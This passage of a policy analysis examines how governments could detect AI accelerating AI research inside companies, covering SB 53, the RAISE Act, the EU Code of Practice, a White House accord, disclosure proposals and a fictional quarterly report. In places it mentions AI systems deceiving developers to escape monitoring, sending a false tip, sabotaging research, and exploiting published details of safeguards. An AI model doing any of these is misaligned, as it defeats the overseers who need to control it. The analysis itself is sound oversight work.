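Companies have a reason to overstate how much AI speeds up their research, since a large speedup may attract investors and recruits. But Chan and colleagues note that companies might also understate automation for fear that governments would intervene.

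The wording of a report can affect what readers learn about AI's effect on research speed as much as the choice of data does. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that one indicator in the private version implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The private version also said it was plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of two overall, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

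## What laws and commitments require companies to report about internal use

Anthropic and OpenAI published most of their research figures by choice. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to tell a state office about risks from internal use. The European Union (EU) has rules that probably cover internal use, and six US companies have made voluntary promises to the White House.

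| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | From 1 January 2027 | Model rules in force since August 2025 | Voluntary, signed September 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same, for models with a link to New York | Providers of models with systemic risk that sign the Code | Six US companies |
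| What they report about internal use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The same | Use of a model in developing other models | Nothing specified |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office | No government recipient specified |
| How often | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | On market release and after material changes | No schedule |
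| Public access | None | None | Not in full | Companies announce a plan for safety controls |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days | None specified |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in law |

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The act's main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every three months, each company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary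 of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. A company can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Doubling the pace of AI research would not by itself meet this definition. A company might mention the doubling when it discusses the risk of losing control, but the law does not require it to.

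The office must limit access to the summaries to staff who need them, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The public sees a more general document, the company's "frontier AI framework", which describes how the company manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Companies must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, but "deploy" means making it available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't require one.

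Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a violation. The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for the leading developers. But a company can be fined for failing to follow its own framework. If a company promised in its framework to measure research speedup each quarter, the state could enforce that promise, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

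#### Incidents and whistleblowers

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it and state whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most types of incident count only if someone has already been harmed. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

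The false murder tip probably would not have qualified, since it injured nobody and caused no large loss. Even if it had qualified, the 15 days would have started only when Anthropic found the tip in its logs, 72 days after the model sent it.

The law also protects employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law's reporting rules. Large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. However, the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would cover a safety engineer who found that a quarterly summary was false, but probably not a researcher who noticed that AI agents now ran most of the team's experiments. California's general whistleblower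 law might help the researcher if they suspected a crime or other violation.

#### What the state will publish

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. In August 2026, before the first yearly incident report was due, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed none as filed. Neither yearly report has to cover the summaries of internal use, so the public may not even learn how many companies sent a summary.

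In a 2025 bill analysis, the California State Assembly described a version of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require them.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT. The text published by the New York State Senate uses the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, and requires the same summaries.

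New York's regulator will have more control over reporting. A company needs the regulator's agreement to report less often than every three months. Companies must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and help fund the regulator, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement identifies the company and its owners but does not list its internal models. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

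The two laws also differ in who else in government can learn of internal use. New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies. SB 53 allows officials to share incident reports and employees' reports, but that provision does not mention the summaries. A federal agency that wanted to compare developers might therefore get the information more easily from New York.

New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation if it decides they would promote safety and transparency. It could arguably use this power to require a research speedup figure without a new law, though a company might object that the RAISE Act is about catastrophic risk and not the pace of research. Starting in 2028, the office will also publish a yearly report, which may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and so could include industry totals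 on internal use.

The RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A developer could argue that a model used only by its California staff is outside the law until it is released.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but Maheshwari and colleagues note that companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

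The Code comes closest to requiring companies to report on AI research. Signatories must give the European AI Office a model report describing how they have used the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). They must also assess the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But a company could report, without giving figures, that its staff use the model to write code and run experiments. Charnock and colleagues find that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what companies should disclose about internal deployments.

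The report may also arrive too late to reveal a model during its release gap. Kwon and Casper explain that signatories must submit the detailed model report when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays internal, the AI Office mainly receives a high-level description of the company's safety processes, along with reports of serious incidents.

#### Whether internal use is covered

Maheshwari and colleagues say the Act does not state explicitly whether it covers internal use. Kwon and Casper think it usually does. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use. The rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market, but Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.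 They argue that a model used by staff for research would count as placed on the market because staff normally connect it to code, tools and computers, making it part of a system.

This reading is plausible but untested, and a recital helps to interpret a law without creating duties of its own. The reading is also somewhat at odds with the point about late reports, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed model report should arguably be due when that use begins.

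The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that this covers, for example, a model built to study AI safety, but not one that helps a company develop commercial products. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service. A developer might argue that this exemption covers using one model to build the next. Kwon and Casper reply that it covers work on a system before anyone uses it, so it ends once staff rely on the system.

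### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

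The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

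None of these commitments mentions internal use. Whether an auditor could examine it would depend on the auditor's contract with the company. Stan points out that there is no deadline for completing an audit. The published commitments also do not require companies to share the auditors' findings with the government or the public.

A separate voluntary framework covers the testing of frontier models. The government finalised it in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether it requires testing before models are used internally or only before they are released.

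### Whether federal law overrides the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a successful court challenge. The White House's national framework for AI was still a proposal in July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

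SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Both states can also let companies follow an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reports. That option does not cover the summaries of internal use, which companies would still have to file with the states.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper argue that these rules share three weaknesses: their scope is unclear, they assess models at fixed moments, and regulators depend on information from the companies.

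#### Unclear scope

Both state laws require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, which Kwon and Casper regard as a critical ambiguity. The duty to send summaries does not include the word and covers internal use of any extent, so a company could not avoid it by arguing that only a few teams used the model.

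The revenue threshold may be a bigger problem. It spares small companies paperwork, which is one of SB 53's stated aims, but it could also exempt a well-funded start-up that never releases its models. Such a company could raise billions of dollars from investors and still have no revenue because it sold nothing. Unless it had a large affiliate, it would not have to publish a framework or send summaries, however advanced its models were, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

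Kwon and Casper suggest applying the rules according to what a system does, such as whether a company relies on it for important work. Regulators would then depend on the company to describe that work accurately. They also suggest a threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model, which would be easier to verify but might not match the risk.

#### Assessment at fixed moments

Companies can change internal models continuously, so an assessment can soon be out of date. If a model improved by 1% each working day, no single change would seem important, but after a quarter with 63 working days the model would be 87% better (1.01^63 ≈ 1.87). The EU's Code requires an updated model report when capabilities change materially, for example because a model gets new tools. The company decides what counts as material, so small changes could add up without triggering an update.

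Quarterly summaries can also miss a short release gap. If a company reports every 13 weeks and uses a new model internally for six weeks before announcing it, those six weeks will more likely than not pass without a report. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, so California could have learned of it from a summary sent on 31 March, a week before the public announcement. If they had started on 1 April, with the same gap, the public would have known about it well before the next summary at the end of June.

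The best defence of a quarterly schedule is that it works better the longer a company uses a model internally before releasing it. If that period lasted more than 13 weeks, at least one summary would be due before the release. Regulators would be most likely to miss models that were about to become public anyway. This defence assumes that the company assesses each new model promptly, but the states require a summary of "any assessment" without setting how often a company must make one.

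#### Dependence on the company's information

Officials in California and New York receive a summary without the test results behind it, and neither law provides a way to verify it independently. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further by letting the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. But officials would first have to know which developer to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying noncompliant models would apply only to those leaving the developer's custody. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025. Like the bill on AI layoffs, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

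A defender of the state laws could argue that summaries are still useful because both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that concealed a known danger would risk a penalty and, in California, exposure by its own safety staff. Short confidential summaries also protect trade secrets better than raw data would. However, the prohibition is a stronger safeguard against outright lies than against optimistic judgements, because the laws excuse statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Kwon and Casper add that bank, nuclear and drug regulators already examine confidential information without publishing it, so secrecy alone does not justify limiting regulators to summaries.

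### What the reports would show about the pace of research

Neither state law requires companies to report a figure for research speedup or any of the 14 measures that Chan and colleagues proposed. The published deadlines for the White House accord do not mention a speedup figure either. The provisions of the EU Code that Maheshwari, Charnock, Kwon and their co-authors describe call for a description of use and an assessment of risk, but not a speedup figure.

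Suppose a new model doubled the pace of a developer's research starting on 1 February 2027. At the end of March, California and New York might receive summaries concluding that internal use posed little catastrophic risk. That conclusion could be correct, and the summaries could meet both laws without mentioning the doubling. The European AI Office might learn that researchers used the model to develop its successor, but perhaps only after the model's release. The developer's outside auditor might know about the doubling and have no duty to tell anyone in government.

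Officials could still learn from a series of summaries. If a company reported in one quarter that people approved every experiment and in the next that agents ran experiments unsupervised for days, officials would have reason to ask how much faster the research had become. Maheshwari and colleagues argue that detailed reports on the automation of AI research could give governments a leading indicator of faster progress. California and New York have already created confidential channels through which companies could submit such reports, but companies decide how much detail to include.

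## Proposals for fuller disclosure to governments and the public

California already receives confidential summaries about internal use, and New York will from January 2027, but companies decide how much to put in them. Several proposals would set the content in advance. In April 2025, before either state had passed its law, Stix and colleagues proposed that companies tell selected officials about a model before using it internally. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, later drafted a common report format to suit California, New York and the EU. Charnock and colleagues wrote a table of questions for developers to answer. OpenAI, itself a developer, proposed a federal law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) under which companies would report on their progress toward self-improving AI.

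| Proposal | Content | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Model's abilities, test results, rules for staff use | Staff with access and selected agencies; an outline for the public | When internal use begins |
| Delaney and colleagues | Argument that internal use is safe, with measures of AI's part in research | Regulators; a redacted summary for the public | Within 14 days of a significant change in risk, and at least every three months |
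| Charnock and colleagues | Abilities, tasks, autonomy and human review | Regulators and evaluators; a general report for the public | After a significant change in use, and at least every 90 days |
| OpenAI | Progress toward self-improving AI | Federal government and the public | No schedule for the measurements; yearly audit of compliance |

### What the reports would contain

Developers usually publish a system card on the day they release a model. Stix and her co-authors want them to write one before internal use begins, and to give it to the staff who will use the model and to selected government agencies. The agencies would also see the rules on who may use the model and for what, and could veto some decisions in high-stakes cases. Under this plan, an agency would have known about Mythos Preview six weeks before the public did. But a system card written before internal use describes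 what a model can do, so it would not show how much research the model was doing three months later.

Stix and her co-authors address their recommendations to companies, and suggest that governments could offer physical protection for data centres, secure energy supplies or faster permits in return.

For the common report format, Delaney and colleagues list further evidence about research itself: the share of software tasks in the company's own code that a model can complete, the computing power used by AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones, and spending on AI for research compared with researchers' salaries. These figures would form part of a "safety case", a structured argument that a model is acceptably safe to use. Their main purpose is to show whether the model could cause harm, for example by sabotaging research, but an official could also use them to look for a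 research speedup.

Under this format, a company would ask whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released. If it is, and it undermines the last safety case, the company would have 14 days to send a new one. For Mythos Preview, the deadline would have been 10 March 2026, four weeks before the public announcement. The quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up. It alone would be enough for a long release gap, such as the roughly six months OpenAI used GPT-4 before releasing it.

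This rule could miss an acceleration that came from a model already on sale. If a company gave its research agents ten times as many chips without changing the model, it might conclude that the system was no riskier than the public version and report nothing. Charnock and colleagues avoid this gap by defining internal deployment to include any model that does "privileged" tasks, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers use the same model.

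On capability, they ask how internal models are related to public ones, how much their abilities differ, how the internal models score on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal AI computing those models use. On usage, they ask which tasks the models do, how long the models typically run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They consider the difference in abilities and the share of reviewed changes to be among the four most important disclosures.

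They also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave that question lower priority. It deserves higher priority for early detection, because a start date takes almost no effort to report and officials could use it to calculate release gaps.

OpenAI proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models, choose the measurements. Developers would give CAISI their figures on recursive self-improvement, and outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically evaluate them. Companies would also publish redacted reports on how they track progress in recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI repeated that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" this progress. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules the same week.

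What companies would have to track depends on the definition of recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI has used the term in two ways. In its June blueprint, OpenAI describes it as AI development "itself accelerated by AI" and sees early signs of it in today's systems. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI was already speeding up parts of research but that this was not recursive self-improvement. A company would have to report a modest speedup now under the June definition, but under the September one it might truthfully report that no recursive self-improvement had occurred yet.

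### What rival forecasters agree on

Members of the *AI 2027* team and the two proponents of *AI as Normal Technology* disagree about the future of AI, but in a joint essay in Asterisk they agreed that frontier developers should have to be open about their safety measures. They also wanted independent audits of models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical experts in government. They wanted the public to learn quickly about capability trends and safety incidents, whereas Stix and her co-authors would give the public little more than an outline of how a company governs internal use.

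The essay does not specify which figures companies should report or how often, so the two camps might no longer agree once a law is being drafted. They also still disagree about whether automated research would cause an explosion in capabilities.

*AI 2027* treats scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that high scores on such tests mean the real work will be easy to automate. Charnock and his co-authors propose that companies report RE-Bench scores, but scores alone would do little to settle this dispute. Figures on how companies use AI would be harder for either side to dismiss.

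### A fictional quarterly report

Suppose a law required quarterly reports, and a fictional developer called Larkfield filed these figures at the end of October. The figures are based on measures that Delaney, Charnock, Chan and their co-authors proposed.

| Figure | April–June | July–September | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI for research, per $1 of researchers' pay | $0.80 | $2.40 | Staff switched to a more expensive model |
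| Share of experimental computing power used by experiments that AI designed | 15% | 45% | Larkfield changed how it classifies experiments |
| Share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviewed | 90% | 50% | Agents made many trivial edits |
| Fall over the quarter in the computing power needed for a fixed test score | 15% | 35% | Human researchers found a better method |

The last row is the closest to a measure of progress. If the computing power needed fell by 15% every quarter, it would fall by about 48% in a year (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). At 35% a quarter, it would fall by about 82% (0.65⁴ ≈ 0.18). The ratio of the two rates is

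ln(0.65) / ln(0.85) ≈ 2.7

so Larkfield's methods were improving about 2.7 times as fast as in the previous quarter.

Any one of these changes would be weak evidence that AI was responsible. Together, they would give an official good reason to suspect that it was, because AI took over more of the experiments in the same quarter that progress accelerated. The official would also have reason to worry about supervision. If the number of pipeline changes rose from 1,000 to 4,000, experts would have reviewed 900 in the first quarter and 2,000 in the second. The number of unreviewed changes would have risen from 100 to 2,000, even though experts reviewed more than twice as many.

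A new data centre could explain several rows, since more chips allow more experiments and more use of AI. To test this, the official could ask for Larkfield's total computing power. Suppose the computing power available for experiments had doubled from 100 units to 200. AI-designed experiments would then have grown from 15 units to 90, and human-designed ones only from 85 to 110. Extra chips alone would probably have increased both by similar proportions.

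The official would find it harder to rule out a human discovery that happened to coincide with heavier use of AI. The official could ask who had proposed the main improvements, or wait for another report. A single discovery would probably raise progress for one quarter, while automated research should keep it high. If the change began on 1 July, the official would first see it in the figures after four months and get the next quarter's figures after seven. That is slow compared with recent gaps between releases, but economists took much longer to recognise the productivity acceleration of the 1990s.

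### How officials could check a report

An auditor could check most of Larkfield's figures against records, comparing spending with invoices and payroll, and experiments with the logs of computing jobs. To check the reported 50% rate of human review, the auditor could draw 200 pipeline changes at random from the company's code history. If experts had reviewed only 80 of them (40%), the reported rate would be almost three standard errors too high. The auditor would also need a definition of "review", because otherwise a quick glance could count the same as a line-by-line check.

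Some developers have already allowed this kind of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock and his co-authors report that all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In a separate review, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which was available to the public only in redacted form.

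An auditor can find problems that readers of the published report cannot. Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objected that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Anthropic had also followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, which could have biased the results toward lower risk. METR learned some of this from documents that Anthropic had not published.

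That review took nine weeks, from 6 March until METR published it on 8 May. It did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the meantime. Such an audit is therefore better at correcting a report than at giving early warning. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a review.

Someone also has to commission the audit. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but did not. OpenAI's blueprint would require large developers to be audited every year.

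#### Whistleblowers

An auditor who samples a company's records cannot find a model that the company left out of them. A large difference between the company's total computing power and the amount it reports might reveal such a model, but employees would be more likely to know about it. Stix and colleagues propose an anonymous reporting platform run by an independent third party, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Their proposal would protect outside evaluators as well as employees.

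Employees can report a false figure only if they know what the company told the government. When reports are filed confidentially, most of the people who could spot an error never see them. Showing the usage figures to staff who work with internal models would help, and Stix and her co-authors already want those staff to receive the system card.

The law would also have to protect whistleblowers outside safety teams. SB 53's whistleblower section covers mainly safety staff, and Abra Ganz and Karl Koch argue in a Transformer opinion piece that its protections are inadequate as written. OpenAI's blueprint would protect employees who report violations of the law. If the law required accurate figures on research, that would include an engineer who knew a figure was false and reported it. But employees can misjudge how much AI contributes to research, as some at Anthropic did with Mythos Preview,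 so officials would have to check tips against the company's records. Stix and her co-authors warn against relying on whistleblowers alone.

### Objections and possible remedies

#### Trade secrets

Competitors could infer from a shift in how a company uses its chips that it had begun to train a new model. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only ratios or general summaries and giving the details to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. For early detection, confidential filing is the best of these remedies because officials get the full figures immediately, but the public then has to trust them to notice a warning and act on it.

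Publishing the figures after a delay would partly correct this. If Larkfield's report became public a year later, outsiders could see whether the government had ignored it. The delay would make the figures less useful to competitors, but also less useful as an early warning.

#### Pressure to race

Charnock et al. and Stix et al. both raise the risk that companies might respond to evidence of a rival's automated research by automating more of their own. OpenAI argues that a lack of shared measurements could also intensify competition. Disclosure might lead a company to slow down if it had overestimated its rivals' progress, or to speed up if it had underestimated it.

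Publishing only industry totals would hide which company's use had changed. Suppose six developers each use 10 units of computing power for research agents, and one increases its use to 40. The total rises from 60 to 90, or by 50%. The public would see the increase but couldn't distinguish it from all six growing by half, which would be less alarming than one company quadrupling its use. Totals also protect secrets poorly in a small industry. If there were only two developers, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Industry totals would therefore be useful alongside confidential company figures, but would not adequately replace them.

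#### Security

A detailed description of a company's safeguards could help a thief or a misbehaving model get past them. Delaney and colleagues would put information about insider threats in a separate confidential annex. They also advise companies to consider that AI systems might obtain a report and use its contents. Figures such as Larkfield's are less dangerous because knowing a company's AI spending would not help anyone steal a model. However, an office holding detailed reports from every developer would attract spies, which is a reason to collect a few figures routinely and leave the technical documents at the company for auditors to inspect.

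#### Cost

Charnock and his co-authors do not estimate the cost of their proposal, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up a reporting process. Tests such as RE-Bench are a recurring cost because they need a lot of computing power and are difficult to run reliably. Delaney and colleagues would let companies reuse recent results and write shorter reports when little had changed. If every significant change triggered a report, reports could still become frequent, and Charnock and his co-authors acknowledge that companies might rush them.

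#### Selective reporting

A company that chooses its own figures can leave out the least convenient ones. The common format discourages this by asking companies to explain why they omitted any listed evidence. But a duty to disclose could discourage companies from measuring things they would rather not know. Charnock and his co-authors mention this risk for internal governance, and it applies equally to research speed. A law could avoid it by requiring companies to collect particular figures, not just to disclose whatever assessments they happen to make.

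Charnock and his co-authors think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written report could later be used against them. That deterrent is weak if nobody outside the company can check the figures, so it depends on audits and whistleblowers.

#### Too few officials

Governments may not have enough experts to use the reports. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the duties listed in OpenAI's blueprint are really a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. The blueprint partly acknowledges this problem by proposing to build up CAISI's staff and expertise before giving it major new responsibilities. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would give CAISI $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

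One analyst could follow the reports, since four figures from each of six developers would give an agency 24 numbers a quarter. Investigating a sudden change would require engineers who understand AI research, some of whom could come from certified assessors. In September 2026, Lehane endorsed two California bills on independent assessors and AI auditors, which had passed the legislature and were awaiting the governor's decision.

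Officials would also need to know what they could do about an alarming figure. OpenAI's blueprint would let CAISI recommend safeguards but not block a release. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a commentary in thezvi, says it is unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggests a model is too dangerous to deploy. The same uncertainty would arise if CAISI found that research had become several times faster.

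## When late detection does harm

A late warning does harm only if an earlier one would have let someone act in time. That depends on the detection delay (d), the time officials need to respond (r), and the time from the start of a change until its damage becomes hard to undo (h). Lateness matters when

d + r > h

Researchers who expect AI to spread slowly think h is long for most of its effects, so even slow statistics may be good enough. Those who expect AI to automate AI research think h could be only months.

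### The case for responding as evidence arrives

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. A health ministry would see a surge of new drugs entering trials long before patients benefited, and would have time to plan. If most of the economy resembles medicine, a government that learns of a change a year late loses little. It may even gain by waiting, because it can see which workers AI affects. A government that retrained thousands of people based on an early forecast might prepare them for jobs that AI was about to take over.

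However, reforms that Kapoor and his co-authors favour would shorten the warning time. They want to know whether drug testing can be made faster, for instance through computer simulation, because bottlenecks also hold back AI's benefits. If regulators cut trials from six years to two, patients would get new drugs four years sooner, but planners would have four years less warning.

They also call for societal resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down, for example, is better protected against a cyberattack whether or not the attacker used AI, and whether or not anyone saw the attack coming. With the response already in place, r is close to zero and d hardly matters. Resilience is probably the best answer to slow detection, but someone has to pay for the preparations before an emergency. Preparations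 also help less with harms that a society cannot absorb, such as losing control of a very capable AI system. Kapoor and his co-authors treat resilience as one of many defences, and they also want early warnings of self-improvement.

### Acceleration inside a few companies

In the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, economic data would be a poor way to detect rapid AI progress. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next. In January 2027, its newest model triples the speed of its research on training methods. OpenBrain keeps the model internal, and only a few dozen US officials know what it can do. By September, a successor makes this research 50 times as fast. The public gets a weaker model in July and learns about the strongest one from a leak in October.

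In the scenario, the research speedup rises from threefold to fiftyfold in eight months. GDP figures for that period would mostly reflect what customers had done with older models. Even a perfect survey of business adoption would miss the speedup, because businesses would not have the new model. By the time it began to spread, OpenBrain would already have decided how closely to supervise its models and how well to protect them from theft.

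The scenario's writers have changed their forecasts several times, moving them both earlier and later. A median here is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is 50% likely to have happened.

| Forecast published | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Later dates than the scenario's own, in which AI automates coding and reaches superintelligence during 2027 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Autonomous coding in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
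| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates than before |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 |

The first two rows come from the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the third from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the fourth from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The rows describe different milestones, so they show the direction of the changes better than their size. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

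The last row comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They define a superhuman AI researcher as one so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their forecast assumes nobody deliberately slows development. Their simpler methods put its arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while one version of their full model gives a median of February 2027. They conclude that pausing or slowing frontier development is urgent.

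METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced this forecast more than any other evidence. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a research speedup of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. If METR is right, some of the closest outside observers of AI research had badly underestimated its pace until someone with inside access measured it. But their surprise is also a reason to doubt the measurement. METR's range for the overall pace was wide, and a forecaster who trusted the earlier model would expect the true figure to be near the bottom of that range.

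Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. These facts don't show that the estimate is wrong, but they make a second assessment, at another company, more valuable.

### How much changes during a delay

The doubling formula used earlier for release gaps also applies to detection delays. A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) during a delay of T months.

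| Doubling time | Growth over a 3-month delay | Growth over a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 10 years | 1.02 times | 1.07 times |

A quantity that doubles every ten years grows by only 7% during a year's delay. Economists took four years to accept the productivity acceleration of the 1990s, and even over that long a delay the quantity would grow by just 32%. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in one year, so a response designed for the last published figure would be far too small.

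The 3.6-month figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR. It concerns the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, not AI's economic effect. A model that can do ten-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks is not necessarily ten times as useful, and most firms may not use it at all. The tasks are also mostly software work with answers a computer can check.

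In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such projections with AI's performance in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by METR's trend were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so test scores may give little idea of when the same ability will reach everyday research. They would be a very useful leading indicator if real work stayed 18 months behind the tests.

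### Which decisions can wait

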